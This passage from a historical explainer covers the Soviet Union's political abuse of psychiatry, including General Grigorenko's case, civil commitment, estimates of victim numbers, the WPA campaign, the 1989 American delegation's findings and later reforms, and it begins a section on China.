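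The Action Group, an association of Soviet human rights campaigners, wrote in a letter to foreign psychiatrists that psychiatric confinement let the authorities keep the trial secret, prevent the accused from speaking in court and isolate them with no time limit. Charles Fairbanks, an American official, argued at a 1983 hearing that even totalitarian laws restrict a government somewhat, and that hospitals allowed the Soviet authorities to escape that restriction (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union*, 1984).

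### Treatment, review and release

If a court found a defendant not responsible, it passed no sentence and ordered treatment until recovery, often in a special psychiatric hospital. Relatives could appeal, but they could not nominate a psychiatrist, so the higher court worked from the same medical report.

The hospitals used strong tranquillisers such as haloperidol and Aminazin, a brand of chlorpromazine. Fairbanks, drawing on research by Amnesty International, also described repeated insulin-induced comas and injections of sulfazin, which caused a fever so severe that patients could hardly function for up to three days. Most former inmates who gave accounts said that staff used sulfazin as a punishment. A doctor confirmed the general practice of punishing patients with drugs when she openly told the 1989 delegation that she had given a patient an extra injection of an antipsychotic for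 singing in the shower.

Doctors were supposed to protect patients from harmful treatment, but they could count a complaint about the hospital as a symptom. They judged the dissident Vladimir Borisov ill partly because "he takes the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors for sadists". A complaint from outside reached the health minister in March 1971, when the physicist Andrei Sakharov sent a telegram about two prisoners on hunger strike against compulsory treatment in Leningrad (*Telegram from Sakharov*, 1971). The minister passed it to the Party's Central Committee, marked secret.

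A commission was supposed to review every patient twice a year. The American delegation found that these reviews usually took less than ten minutes and involved no independent decision. Chernyshov's interview in February 1971 lasted five minutes. He said his views had changed and asked what the doctors were treating him for. One replied that they did not care what his views were, as long as he did not have any. His drug treatment began two days later.

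According to the Action Group, the authorities regarded renouncing one's convictions as the main sign of recovery. Chernyshov's case suggests renouncing them was not always enough, but refusing was worse. Grigorenko met an engineer, Pyotr Lysak, who had spent seven years in hospital after speaking up for students expelled for political reasons. Lysak wrote a complaint every day. Special hospitals did not usually discharge people who denied they were ill, so the staff put each complaint in his file and cited it as grounds for further treatment.

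A court could also refuse to end compulsory treatment when experts recommended it. In January 1971 a Moscow court considered a petition from a commission of experts, represented by Yakov Landau of the Serbsky Institute, to end the compulsory treatment of Viktor Kuznetsov. The prosecutor asked the court to keep him in hospital "in view of the gravity of Kuznetsov's guilt", and the court agreed. Kuznetsov had no guilt in law, because he was in hospital on the ground that he had not been responsible for his actions.

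Doctors did sometimes free people. Grigorenko tells of a young man who refused to give false evidence in a murder case, so an investigator sent him for examination. His hospital doctor was honest and got the diagnosis annulled, but it took six years. Grigorenko concluded that a system in which the only hope was someone's honesty was "absolutely worthless".

After release, patients' names went on the psychiatric register, a list known to the police. Being on it restricted their rights and often made it hard to find work or claim social security. Most people on the register had nothing to do with politics. The Ministry of Health's chief psychiatrist said it contained 5.6 million people in early 1988, but the state statistics office gave 10.4 million for the same date, according to Reddaway. People who wanted their names removed needed a new medical opinion, and from 1988 some went to the Independent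 Psychiatric Association, a new group that examined them in private apartments.

### How diagnosis and danger reinforced each other

Commitment laws usually require both a mental disorder and a danger, so if doctors or judges apply one condition too broadly, the other still limits who can be committed. An eccentric who threatens nobody stays at home, even if doctors call the eccentricity a disorder, and a dangerous person who is sane goes before a criminal court.

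In Soviet political cases, a single act met both conditions. Social dangerousness, the legal test for compulsory treatment, did not require violence. The American delegation concluded that any breach of the criminal code apparently counted as socially dangerous. It also concluded that the courts almost automatically treated breaches of the political articles as a special danger, which justified sending the person to a special hospital. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the law prohibits an act because it is socially dangerous, not the other way round. But if every crime is dangerous by definition, a judge does not have to decide separately whether the act was dangerous.

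Someone who wrote letters proposing a council to supervise the Politburo therefore seemed both ill and dangerous, and each new letter strengthened both impressions. If the legal test had covered only violence, a person with a broad diagnosis might have ended up as an outpatient with an insulting label. With a broad legal test but a narrow diagnosis, they would have gone to prison, which was also bad, but for a fixed term and after a trial they could attend.

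The Party's own papers also merge illness with danger. On 22 January 1970, two days after the KGB chief Yuri Andropov circulated the Krasnodar report on dangerous mental patients, the Politburo acted on a KGB request and instructed the health ministry, the KGB and the interior ministry to propose measures for the detection, registration, treatment and, "in certain cases, the isolation" of the mentally ill. The Bukovsky Archives' *Abuse of Psychiatry, Krasnodar KGB report* (2016) includes the minute. It does not mention dissidents, and it would look like ordinary health planning if the KGB had not asked for it.

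### The case of General Grigorenko

Grigorenko, who spent 34 years in the Soviet army, criticised the "Khrushchev cult" at a Party meeting in 1961, according to Time. The authorities arrested him under Article 70 in 1964. The Serbsky Institute diagnosed paranoid development of the personality, with "reformist ideas" and early hardening of the arteries in the brain. He entered the Leningrad special hospital that August. The following March a commission judged him to be in "good remission", and he went home in April 1965, after Khrushchev had lost power.

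Grigorenko went on campaigning, above all for the Crimean Tatars, whom Stalin had deported to Central Asia in 1944. In May 1969 he flew to Tashkent after being called to help defend ten of them in court, but the call was a trap and he was arrested. A Chronicle of Current Events' *Grigorenko's prison diary, February 1970* (1970) summarises the notes he smuggled out of a KGB prison there. He was charged under Article 190-1, went on hunger strike, and described guards beating and force-feeding him. He sent fifteen formal complaints to the chief prosecutors of Uzbekistan and the Soviet Union and received no answer.

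On 18 August 1969 four psychiatrists under Professor Detengof examined Grigorenko in Tashkent for about three hours. He watched them repeat one another's tests and argue over the results. They also had the Serbsky Institute's 1964 findings. Their report, which the U.S. Senate printed in the record of a 1972 hearing, portrays him as energetic and inquisitive. The psychiatrists concluded that he was sane, and that his activity had a purpose and related to real events.

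The investigators responded by ordering another examination. They flew Grigorenko to the Serbsky Institute in October and kept him in solitary confinement. He refused to answer questions unless he could write down his own replies. In 1964 a doctor there had asked why he had turned against the state when the military academy paid him 800 roubles a month. He told her he couldn't breathe, and she noted the answer with evident delight, as if it proved he was mad.

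The commission met on 19 November under the institute's director, Georgy Morozov. Its members included Lunts and a man in a brown suit who wore no white coat. They questioned Grigorenko for twenty minutes. Morozov argued that treatment had made him behave normally after 1964, meaning that he had written nothing for circulation, and that he had since relapsed. Grigorenko replied that he had changed his mind without help from psychiatry. He said he had once organised a secret group to overthrow the government and now campaigned openly for the state to obey its own laws. OSA Archivum's *AS 560. Forensic Psychiatric Report on Petr Grigorenko* (1969) records the commission's finding that he was mentally ill and needed hospital treatment.

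A Chronicle of Current Events' *The trial of P.G. Grigorenko, February 1970* (1970) reports that the judge in Tashkent refused to bring Grigorenko to court or to appoint a third commission to settle the disagreement between the first two. His lawyer, Sophia Kalistratova, could not visit him and learned only at the trial that the prosecution had added more serious charges. His wife had a few hours to read 6,000 pages of evidence. Detengof then withdrew his finding that Grigorenko was sane, without having examined him again, and the judge refused to call any other member of the Tashkent commission. The court sent Grigorenko to a special hospital until he recovered.

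Kalistratova appealed to the Uzbek Supreme Court without success. Sakharov and three colleagues then complained to the Soviet procurator-general, one of the two officials who had ignored Grigorenko's letters. According to A Chronicle of Current Events' *The fate of Pyotr Grigorenko, June 1970* (1970), they pointed out that only five of the 106 witnesses investigators had questioned appeared in court, and that the court had examined only three of the 300 documents it considered criminal.

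From June 1970 Grigorenko was in the special hospital at Chernyakhovsk, where he shared a cell of six square metres with a delirious man who had stabbed his wife to death. Two men in plain clothes visited and urged him to renounce his beliefs. He refused to talk to them, and afterwards the staff made him exercise with aggressive patients. When a review commission asked about his convictions in January 1971, he answered that they were "not like gloves" and could not easily be changed, and the commission prolonged his treatment. He spent almost four years in special confinement before the authorities moved him to an ordinary hospital.

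In 1979 a team that included Stone and Reich examined Grigorenko in New York. They found no mental illness and no sign of an earlier one in his history. Ten years had passed, and American doctors then had political reasons to want this answer, but it matched what the Tashkent commission had found in 1969 and what Gluzman had concluded from a distance in 1971. In 1991 a commission of psychiatrists from across the Soviet Union reviewed the files for six months and reversed the official diagnosis.

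The case is instructive because one of the checks worked. Independent-minded doctors examined Grigorenko carefully and found him sane, in a report written on KGB premises. But only the investigators, not Grigorenko, could ask for another opinion when they disliked the result.

### Commitment without a court

The civil route required no criminal charge. According to Human Rights Watch, bosses and spouses used it to get rid of people they found troublesome, and these victims outnumbered the dissidents but attracted far less publicity. The Soviet Union had no law on psychiatric care until 1988. The new law let patients appeal, first to the chief psychiatrist and eventually to a court, but the chief psychiatrist also ordered the compulsory examinations.

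Reddaway describes a case from March 1989, a year after the law took effect. Yu. I. Sobolev, a former director of a timber yard, had expressed "undesirable ideas" at an election meeting. The district Party secretary telephoned a deputy police chief and said that Sobolev must be taken out of circulation. The deputy chief telephoned a psychiatrist, who ordered Sobolev's admission without having seen him. The hospital found him normal. The psychiatrist later asked a reporter, "What's one to do, if one's given an order?" Reddaway answers that many Soviet psychiatrists in the same position had found unheroic ways to avoid taking part.

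A reviewer in The New York Review of Books insisted that relatives, friends and colleagues had very rarely helped to put dissidents in hospital. Officials also used hospitals to clear the streets. Before the 1980 Moscow Olympics, Andropov reported in a top-secret memorandum, cited by van Voren, that the KGB, the police and the health authorities were arranging "preventive isolation" for mentally ill people with aggressive intentions.

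Officials could reverse a civil commitment quickly if they wanted to, because there was no judgment to overturn. When the biologist Zhores Medvedev was taken to hospital by force in May 1970, scholars, writers and veteran Party members protested at once. According to the day-by-day account reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Zhores Medvedev in a Psychiatric Hospital*, a health official who said he knew nothing of the case telephoned the doctor responsible, got no satisfactory explanation and summoned him to Moscow. The next day psychiatrists at the health ministry agreed to convene a new commission, which the court in Tashkent had refused Grigorenko. Medvedev was free after less than three weeks. Few patients had such supporters, and a Soviet journalist whom Reddaway cites wrote that people who interceded for victims in later years risked serious punishment.

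### How many people

Estimates of the number of victims run from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest figures count people whose names were known outside the hospitals. Human Rights Watch reports that for many years before 1986, between 200 and 300 known political prisoners were in psychiatric detention at any one time. A biographical dictionary published in 1990 lists 340 victims, and van Voren's organisation had more than a thousand names. These numbers are compatible, because if 250 people were in hospital at a time and stayed for an average of five years, about 1,250 would have passed through in 25 years.

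An associate of the Serbsky Institute counted 370 people charged under Article 70 or 190-1 whom the institute had examined since 1961. He acknowledged that the total could be higher, because political cases also came in under other charges, such as hooliganism. Western observers in the 1970s thought special hospitals held about 1,000 dissenters and ordinary ones substantially more, according to the press report *Punitive Medicine*.

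The larger figures come from Russian archives. In 1994 and 1995 a commission of Moscow psychiatrists found about 2,000 political cases in the records of five special hospitals. Anatoly Prokopenko, who worked from secret Party documents and hospital records, put the number at 15,000 people and later at 20,000 or more. A Russian state commission wrote in 2000 that the authorities had illegally put hundreds of thousands of people in psychiatric institutions over the whole Soviet period.

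Political prosecutions alone could hardly account for Prokopenko's 20,000 patients. Andropov reported that courts had sentenced about 5,000 people under the two main political articles between 1958 and 1975. People declared insane received no sentence, so his count may leave them out. Even if the KGB was right that half of those arrested were mentally ill, and all of those people went to hospital, they would add only about 5,000. The total of 20,000 is therefore plausible only if it includes other charges, other decades or people who were never charged.

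The state commission's figure must also include much of what van Voren calls the "grey zone", people who spent shorter periods in hospital because they had complained about an official, quarrelled with the local authorities or behaved unconventionally. Sobolev was clearly a victim of political abuse, and a woman whose husband wanted her out of the apartment was a victim of something else, but a worker who had reported a corrupt manager could be counted either way. Van Voren is confident that the true number of victims runs into the thousands. The figure of 20,000 is harder to judge because many of the archives are still closed.

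## What ended the Soviet practice

The Communist Party had confirmation of the abuse before most of the victims entered hospital. Sergei Pisarev, a Party official who had criticised the secret police, campaigned against psychiatric repression after leaving the special hospital in Leningrad in 1955. The Party's Central Committee appointed a commission, which concluded that political abuse was taking place. According to van Voren, its report was then shelved. Later critics sent their evidence abroad, to readers outside the Party's control.

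### Evidence from inside the country

Western psychiatrists had heard since the mid-1960s that Soviet hospitals were holding dissidents, but they began to discuss it seriously only in 1971, when the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out photocopies of forensic reports on prominent cases. Foreign doctors could then read the Soviet examiners' findings and ask whether the symptoms justified the diagnosis.

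In the same year Semyon Gluzman, a young psychiatrist in Kiev, wrote his own report on General Grigorenko. He could not examine the general, so he worked from written material, and he concluded that Grigorenko was sane. A diagnosis from a distance is weak evidence by itself, but this one came from a doctor with Soviet training. In 1972 the courts sentenced both Bukovsky and Gluzman. Bukovsky received seven years of prison and labour camp and five of exile, and Gluzman received seven years of camp and three of exile. They met in a camp, where they wrote a manual on how dissidents should behave during a psychiatric examination.

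Bukovsky's imprisonment became awkward for the Soviet leaders. In 1976 Enrico Berlinguer, the head of the Italian Communist Party, wrote to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev about him. According to Bukovsky's *Deportation or the Madhouse*, the Politburo replied that he was in prison for his acts, not his opinions, and was a citizen "who bears full responsibility for what he does". The same state had earlier kept him in psychiatric hospitals. That December it exchanged him for Luis Corvalán, the imprisoned leader of the Chilean Communists.

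In January 1977 the paramedic Alexander Podrabinek and several other dissidents founded the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes. Over four years it published more than 1,500 pages, including 22 bulletins, and documented over 400 cases. Its members sent the bulletins to Soviet officials and asked them to point out any mistakes.

The Commission's psychiatrists examined people who had been in hospital or feared they soon would be. Alexander Voloshanovich did this work until he had to emigrate in February 1980, and Anatoly Koryagin took over. If the police later seized someone the psychiatrists had found healthy, the Commission could produce a recent medical opinion to show that the reason was not medical. This gave dissidents the independent second opinion that the courts had denied Grigorenko, though no Soviet court had to accept it.

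The authorities responded by arresting the people involved in the Commission. Koryagin published an article about his patients in the British medical journal The Lancet in 1981, and a court sentenced him to seven years in camps and five in exile, though van Voren puts the total at fourteen years. The last member still at liberty, a worker named Feliks Serebrov, received five years of camp and five of exile in July 1981, and the Commission ceased to exist.

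Bukovsky's files and the Commission's examinations of more than fifty people convinced most psychiatric associations abroad that something was badly wrong. But this evidence didn't stop the practice, and the number of known political prisoners in psychiatric hospitals did not fall until 1986.

### From silence to condemnation abroad

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), the international federation of national psychiatric societies, refused even to discuss the Soviet abuse of psychiatry at its 1971 congress in Mexico City, according to van Voren's *Peter Reddaway, PhD* (2025), an obituary of the political scientist who led much of the Western campaign. Oxana Kosenko and Florian Steger's *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, which draws on German archives, reports that psychiatrists at the congress wanted fuller documentation before making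 a statement. In May 1972 the WPA circulated an American statement against detaining people for political dissent, and a West German one followed, but no member society reacted to either.

Kosenko and Steger attribute this caution partly to détente, the easing of tension between East and West, which had made scientific exchange possible. Psychiatrists also disagreed about how broadly to define schizophrenia, and many did not want to condemn colleagues before clarifying the facts.

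The WPA held a symposium on schizophrenia in Soviet Armenia and Georgia in October 1973. One of the speakers, the West German psychiatrist Gerd Huber, asked the association's secretary general, Denis Leigh, to press for an international commission to examine the dissidents. Huber wrote that he was in a precarious position because psychiatry had already served political ends in Nazi Germany. Leigh refused, saying that no national society had complained about the Soviet one.

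The Soviet psychiatric society instead invited the participants to the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. Thirteen Western psychiatrists went for one day, looked at six medical records and took part in examining one dissident, whom their hosts presented as typical of the group. The visitors drew no firm conclusion, but Soviet propaganda spread the story that they had confirmed the diagnoses. In 1975 Leigh said that they had attended in a private capacity.

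The visit did start an argument in the British Medical Journal. John Wing, a British authority on schizophrenia, wrote in 1974 that he would not diagnose any mental disorder in people whose only symptom was an alternative to Marxist theory. He also made a point in the Soviet doctors' favour. If a man with slowly developing schizophrenia did something that would bring him at least three years in a labour camp, a doctor might declare him not responsible in the belief that this spared him something worse. This defence depends on the man being ill. Walter von Baeyer, a former vice president of the WPA, replied with an analysis of Grigorenko's case and found nothing absurd, bizarre or egocentric in the general's ideas of reform.

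By 1977 the campaigners had enough support for a vote at the WPA's congress in Honolulu. *World Psychiatric Congress* (1977), an internal report by the USSR Ministry of Health, describes how Soviet psychiatrists travelled to Bulgaria, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and East Germany to agree a common position, and how the ministry arranged symposia with foreign guests. The Soviet delegation accepted the congress's new code of ethics, which forbade the abuse of psychiatry, but opposed both an Anglo-Australian resolution condemning the abuse in the Soviet Union and an American proposal for a committee to investigate cases.

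The WPA adopted both. The ministry complained that each national society had from one or two to thirty votes, depending on its financial contribution. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry* said that year that the resolution had passed only narrowly, so the weighting may well have decided the result. The ministry nevertheless told its superiors that Soviet psychiatry had won the "moral victory".

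Western societies then sent lists of patients and asked for the medical reasons for holding them, and the Soviet society gave only superficial information. In January 1983 it resigned from the WPA to avoid expulsion, citing a "slanderous campaign" and blaming the American and British associations in particular.

The condemnation mattered to Soviet officials, who worked to prevent it and afterwards sent senior psychiatrists abroad to explain it away. But for nine years they mainly tried to manage the criticism. They destroyed the Working Commission after the vote in Honolulu, and once they left the WPA they no longer had to answer its questions. As late as January 1988 Georgy Morozov, the director of the Serbsky Institute, called the allegations unfounded. Health ministry officials wanted an apology before they would rejoin the WPA.

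### A government that wanted better relations

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985 and began reforms. During 1986 and 1987 the authorities quietly released about 70 activists from psychiatric detention. Reddaway told an American commission in 1989 that the Foreign Ministry had spent nearly three years trying to improve the country's human rights image, which psychiatric abuse had badly damaged. The question of releasing political prisoners had also become an obstacle at the Vienna conference reviewing the Helsinki accords, the 1975 East-West agreement that included human rights.

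The Soviet Foreign Ministry and the US State Department negotiated for more than a year over an American inspection. The Soviet side rejected the American Psychiatric Association, one of its harshest critics, as a partner but agreed to an official delegation that included the association's members and staff. The health ministry and the KGB put up obstacles, but the Foreign Ministry overruled them, according to Roth (2021) in *Jonas Rappeport*. Loren Roth, an American professor of psychiatry, led the delegation's medical work.

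The 26 members included fourteen psychiatrists, a psychologist, two lawyers and six interpreters. They worked in the Soviet Union from 26 February to 12 March 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Have Been Cut, Team Says* reported. Their visit avoided several weaknesses of the 1973 visit to the Serbsky. The Americans chose the patients themselves, from cases in which they suspected political motives. According to *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* (1990), they also chose four hospitals, two of them special hospitals, and named them only a week before arriving, which left little time to prepare the wards.

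Three teams conducted the interviews, each with a research psychiatrist, a forensic specialist and a Russian-speaking psychiatrist who had trained in the Soviet Union and emigrated. An interview often took five hours. The examiners used standard sets of questions for psychotic and personality disorders, so that another doctor could see how they had reached a diagnosis. Another set covered the arrest, the commitment, the person's legal rights, the treatment and any history of dangerous behaviour. Where they could, the teams checked the answers with relatives.

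The visit almost collapsed over the order of questioning. The leading Soviet psychiatrist demanded that his colleagues interview the patients first or jointly with the Americans. Roth refused because he feared they would intimidate the patients. Under the compromise, Soviet psychiatrists watched in silence, asked their own questions afterwards and then discussed each case with the visitors. Former patients never wanted to enter a hospital again, so the Americans saw them in a hotel. The visitors had expected frightened witnesses, but the former patients were pleased to have someone examine them carefully.

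### What the delegation found

The Americans had asked to see 37 people several months before the visit. They removed four names because one person had died, one had emigrated to the United States, one had moved to an ordinary prison and one they could not identify from the information available. The man who had died, Mikhail Ivankov, had belonged to the crew of the Tuapse, a Soviet ship that Taiwan captured in 1954. He applied for asylum in the United States, changed his mind and went home to his family in 1956. The authorities arrested him on his return because he had witnessed an incident they denied, and he spent the rest of his life in psychiatric detention.

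Of the remaining 33, Soviet hospitals discharged 17 before or during the visit. Human Rights Watch regarded this as the most graphic admission that the detentions were unjust. The discharges are strong evidence of that, because the request for the names seems a more likely explanation than 17 recoveries within a few months. The teams eventually examined 27 people, 15 still in hospital and 12 who had left.

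| Group | Number examined | What the American examiners found |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 12 | 9 had no past or current mental disorder, and 3 had fairly mild symptoms that would not usually justify compulsory admission in the West |
| Still in hospital | 15 | 9 had severe psychotic disorders, and 5 or 6 had no mental disorder |

The two figures in the last row come from different counts. Human Rights Watch lists five healthy patients, then adds Alexander Ilchenko, a recently admitted human rights activist, for a total of six. The delegation's report, as Roth quotes it, gives a total of five, including a patient still under forensic evaluation who appears to be Ilchenko. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the examiners.

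A delegation member told Congress that Soviet doctors had diagnosed schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder in 24 of the 27 people the Americans assessed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. The Americans found severe psychosis in nine. They judged that the authorities had confined 11 of the 12 released people for essentially political reasons.

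Most of the nine psychotic patients' names came from a State Department list that the American Psychiatric Association had not verified and had added under pressure. Some of the campaigners' cases therefore involved people who were seriously ill, although an ill person can still be in hospital for a political reason. The findings do not show what proportion of people in Soviet hospitals were sane, because the delegation had picked cases that already looked political.

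The Americans also had no working access to police files, and the hospitals withheld some medical records or produced them late. Patients in the special hospitals at Kazan and Chernyakhovsk told the visitors that staff had threatened to punish them for criticising the hospitals. When two young psychiatrists came to the delegation's hotel in Kazan and began to explain what the hospital had concealed, the hospital's deputy director threw them out. In response to the findings, the Soviet government objected that the Americans had taken every patient's word at face value. This objection carries some weight against the accounts of arrest and treatment, which the missing files might have confirmed, but much less against the delegation's diagnoses, which were based on direct examination.

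The delegation reviewed old cases and did not search for new criminal commitments. It could not determine whether these were continuing, but it did come across one new political case of civil commitment.

### The late report and the vote in Athens

The visit ended in March, but the report appeared only on 12 July. Nobody had chosen its writers in advance, the members disagreed about how to interpret what they had seen, and the State Department pressed them to soften the conclusions. The American Psychiatric Association had agreed to say nothing to the press until publication. In the meantime, Soviet officials claimed that the delegation had approved of their hospitals. Some members then spoke out and received sharp reprimands.

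Because of the delay, the five healthy people stayed in detention for months after the Americans had identified them. Alexander Churkin, the health ministry's chief psychiatrist, said of the visitors, "They have a right to their opinion", and that it would not change a patient's treatment. Four of the five were free by October, and the hospital authorities moved the fifth to an ordinary hospital.

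It also weakened the campaign within the WPA. In May 1989, with the report still unfinished, the association's leaders arranged provisional membership for the Soviet society. Many national societies held their annual meetings before the summer and decided how to vote without having read the findings. The American association used the findings, and in September it voted against supporting readmission and demanded that the Soviet society account for past abuse and set up safeguards against further abuse.

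The WPA met in Athens in October. Soviet authorities refused visas to the new Independent Psychiatric Association, so Gluzman spoke for the critics. He quoted the Soviet press against the official delegation, including a KGB colonel's admission in the magazine Ogonyok that he had helped put sane dissidents in hospital. The Soviet psychiatrists denied any political abuse. Yury Reshetov, the diplomat who in practice ran their delegation, first conceded only that abuse "could have taken place". Western doctors told him that the Soviet society would have to admit political abuse to rejoin the WPA. He then accepted that abuse had "occurred", some of it for political reasons, and attributed it to earlier "political conditions".

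Reshetov and the Western delegates had negotiated this wording without the Soviet psychiatrists in the room, and it does not name anyone responsible. But the Soviet society also withdrew in writing its 1983 accusation of slander, which helped persuade the British to support readmission. The final vote was 291 to 45, with 19 abstentions. The conditions included an inspection within a year and a special meeting to consider suspension if abuse continued. The society also promised to have victims' cases reviewed. Koryagin gave up his WPA membership in protest, saying he would not belong to the same organisation as Soviet "criminals".

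Most Soviet newspapers did not report the conditions. A week after the vote, a member of the Soviet delegation asked the WPA to change "occurred" to "may have occurred" and to delete the word "political" from "political conditions". The WPA refused. But in April 2021 it congratulated Anatoly Smulevich, a main researcher on sluggish schizophrenia, on his ninetieth birthday and thanked him for his contribution to psychiatry. Van Voren noted this with dismay.

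### Reforms that changed little

By then the Soviet government could point to two reforms of its own. The first was a statute on psychiatric care, which took effect in March 1988. It granted the right of appeal, and its drafters asked for the least restrictive treatment, but they kept the vague language that had made the old system useful to the authorities. The chief psychiatrist could order an examination without consent if a person's actions suggested a disorder, posed an immediate danger and disrupted social order or broke "the rules of socialist community". In criminal cases, a "doubt" about the mental health of someone accused of a socially dangerous act was enough to require an examination. According to the journalist Leonid Zagalsky, whom Reddaway cites, health ministry directives then undermined even the statute's better parts.

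Sergei Kuznetsov, a journalist in Sverdlovsk, went through the new system after his arrest in December 1988 for slandering the police and the KGB. His lawyers could not prevent compulsory examinations, first locally and then at the Serbsky Institute. The experts found him fit to stand trial, which their predecessors might not have done, and he received three years in a labour camp. An appeal freed him in January 1990. Officials at the Serbsky, where he had spent more than a month, told a public meeting that they had never heard of the case.

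The second reform moved 11 of the 16 special hospitals from the interior ministry to the health ministry. These became "strict observation" hospitals, but the buildings, staff and practices stayed the same, and the medical personnel kept their interior ministry ranks. Sychevka, a special hospital west of Moscow, changed ministries in January 1989. That December, 17 of its patients signed an appeal, later smuggled out, that described brutality and the use of drugs as punishment.

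Officials also reported removing about 736,000 people from the psychiatric register, which still left millions on it. The heads of the profession kept their posts. Reddaway estimated in July 1989 that about a tenth of the necessary reform had happened, and warned that a repressive new leader could easily restart the practice.

A change to the criminal law probably did more than either reform. In April 1989 the authorities repealed Article 190-1, on slander, and rewrote Article 70, on agitation. Most of the well-known dissidents had been sent to a psychiatrist after being charged under these articles. The change made it harder to use a broad diagnosis to commit someone through the criminal courts, although civil commitment was still possible.

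### Outside pressure or political change

The timing supports the view that Gorbachev ended the abuse and that critics abroad achieved little. Known cases did not fall after the condemnation of 1977 or the withdrawal of 1983, and the releases began only under Gorbachev, who was also loosening controls on speech in general. From 1988 Soviet journalists could publish what dissidents had gone to prison for writing. Foreign psychiatrists had no power to bring that about or to repeal Article 190-1.

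The authorities released the patients whose names foreigners knew, often just before or after foreigners visited, and a general policy of reform does not explain that pattern. Seventeen people on the American list went free around the time of the visit, and Ilchenko left hospital the day after the delegation went home. Reddaway thought that local officials had committed Ilchenko because they failed to notice that his name was already on record in the West. He suspected that Moscow had told its officials to avoid criminal commitments in political cases and to release anyone whose civil commitment became known abroad. He had no copy of such an order, but the pattern of releases is consistent with one.

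The pattern has another possible explanation. Dissidents with a reputation abroad were often the people whose sanity was easiest to see, so a government releasing its least defensible cases might have started with them anyway. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because Reddaway later found in Politburo minutes and other official papers that high-ranking officials had closely followed foreign reactions to these cases.

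The Foreign Ministry's behaviour links the two explanations. It overruled the health ministry and the KGB because the abuse was damaging relations with the West, and the abuse was doing that damage only because campaigners had spent nearly twenty years making it notorious. Gorbachev's government wanted good relations with the West, which its critics could withhold. Brezhnev's government had wanted them less, or had thought they required too many concessions. Political change was therefore probably necessary, and the outside campaign gave the reformers a list of names, a reason to act and a standard by which others could judge them. The campaign did much less for people unknown abroad, such as Sobolev, who was committed in March 1989, around the time of the American visit.

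### The rules left behind

The Declaration of Hawaii, adopted in Honolulu, was the first international code of ethics for psychiatrists. Clarence Blomquist, the Swedish professor of medical ethics who wrote it, tried to balance the European tradition, in which the doctor decides what is best for the patient, with the American emphasis on individual rights. The declaration requires informed consent, confidentiality and an independent check on compulsory treatment, and it forbids the use of psychiatry to mistreat people. Enforcement was weak. The Soviet delegation accepted the declaration while denying that it applied to anything in the Soviet Union, and according to Human Rights Watch, the WPA never really used the procedure for reviewing abuse that it had set up the same year.

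In 1996 the World Psychiatric Association replaced its 1977 Declaration of Hawaii with the Madrid Declaration, which allows treatment against a patient's will only when withholding it would endanger the patient or others. Psychiatrists who assess someone for a third party, such as a court, must first explain the purpose of the assessment and how others will use the findings.

In December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved, the United Nations General Assembly adopted principles for the protection of people with mental illness. They require diagnosis by internationally accepted medical standards, which would have ruled out a condition that only one school of psychiatry recognised. They also state that political status can never be a basis for diagnosis, and that disagreement with a community's prevailing political values can never be a determining factor. The principles entitle patients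 held against their will to a lawyer and to review by an independent body, but they are not binding, and no court enforces them directly.

Russia and several other former Soviet republics later wrote professional independence and limits on involuntary commitment into their laws. Richard Bonnie, an American law professor, told Psychiatric News that the dispute had also shaped American practice by helping to establish that a psychiatrist's power to treat people against their will needs criteria set by society and review by outsiders.

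In 1979 the European Court of Human Rights set binding limits on psychiatric detention in the case of Frits Winterwerp, a Dutch patient whose detention the courts had repeatedly renewed without hearing him. The Court held that a state may detain someone as mentally ill only if objective medical evidence shows a real disorder, the disorder is serious enough to require confinement, and it persists for as long as the confinement does. The judges added that a state may not detain people merely because their views or behaviour depart from what is normal in their society, and they found that Winterwerp should have had a hearing. The Serbsky's doctors would have claimed to meet the medical conditions, but a trial like Grigorenko's, held without the defendant, would still have violated the right to a hearing. The Soviet Union never joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so its patients could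 not bring such a case.

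## China, Russia since 1991, and cases in democracies

Soviet psychiatry combined a broad diagnosis, a single permitted school of psychiatry, police influence over the examiners and a criminal law that treated opinions as dangerous. Because these were all present at once, we cannot tell from the Soviet record alone which of them political abuse depends on. China adopted Soviet theory but seldom used the best-known Soviet diagnosis. Russia after 1991 kept many of the old psychiatrists but passed a far better law. A few cases of abuse occurred in democracies despite independent courts and a free press.

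### What Chinese psychiatrists published

Late in 1989 the human rights researcher Robin Munro read in a Chinese legal textbook that about 12% of a group of detainees sent for psychiatric examination had been "political cases". He searched the professional literature, printed in small runs for specialists, and found dozens of similar percentages. In *Judicial Psychiatry in China and its Political Abuses*, Munro (2000) used these figures to argue that China had a long record of abuse like the Soviet one, and possibly larger. Critics of the Soviet Union had worked mainly from individual cases, because Soviet authors published no such figures.

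The largest set of figures comes from Jia Yicheng, China's senior forensic psychiatrist, who in 1987 combined twelve local studies of 7,699 criminal defendants whom psychiatrists had examined. Police had arrested 1,621 of them, or 21%, for "reactionary or counterrevolutionary" speech or action, and only murder accounted for more arrests. The political share was 27.5% in the six studies that ran from the 1950s to 1976 and about 3% in the six that covered 1981 to 1986. Munro found higher shares in other studies, usually 10 to 15% for the 1980s, and a fall to a few percent in the 1990s.

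A 1994 textbook by a leading Beijing psychiatrist divides paranoid psychosis into "litigious mania" and "political mania". It describes people with political mania as avid students of politics who form their own theories and try to spread them. Its example is a man who quit his job to research "modern humanism", sent very long manuscripts to newspapers and the Academy of Social Sciences, and asked foreigners to publish them when nobody in China would.

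Psychiatrists at a police hospital in Hangzhou reported 41 political patients between 1978 and 1989, or 7.8% of admissions. The share was highest in 1978 (17.1%), the year of the Democracy Wall protests, and in 1989 (14.6%), the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Unrest may draw in some disturbed people, but the police also arrest more people in such years, and the doctors saw only those the police brought.

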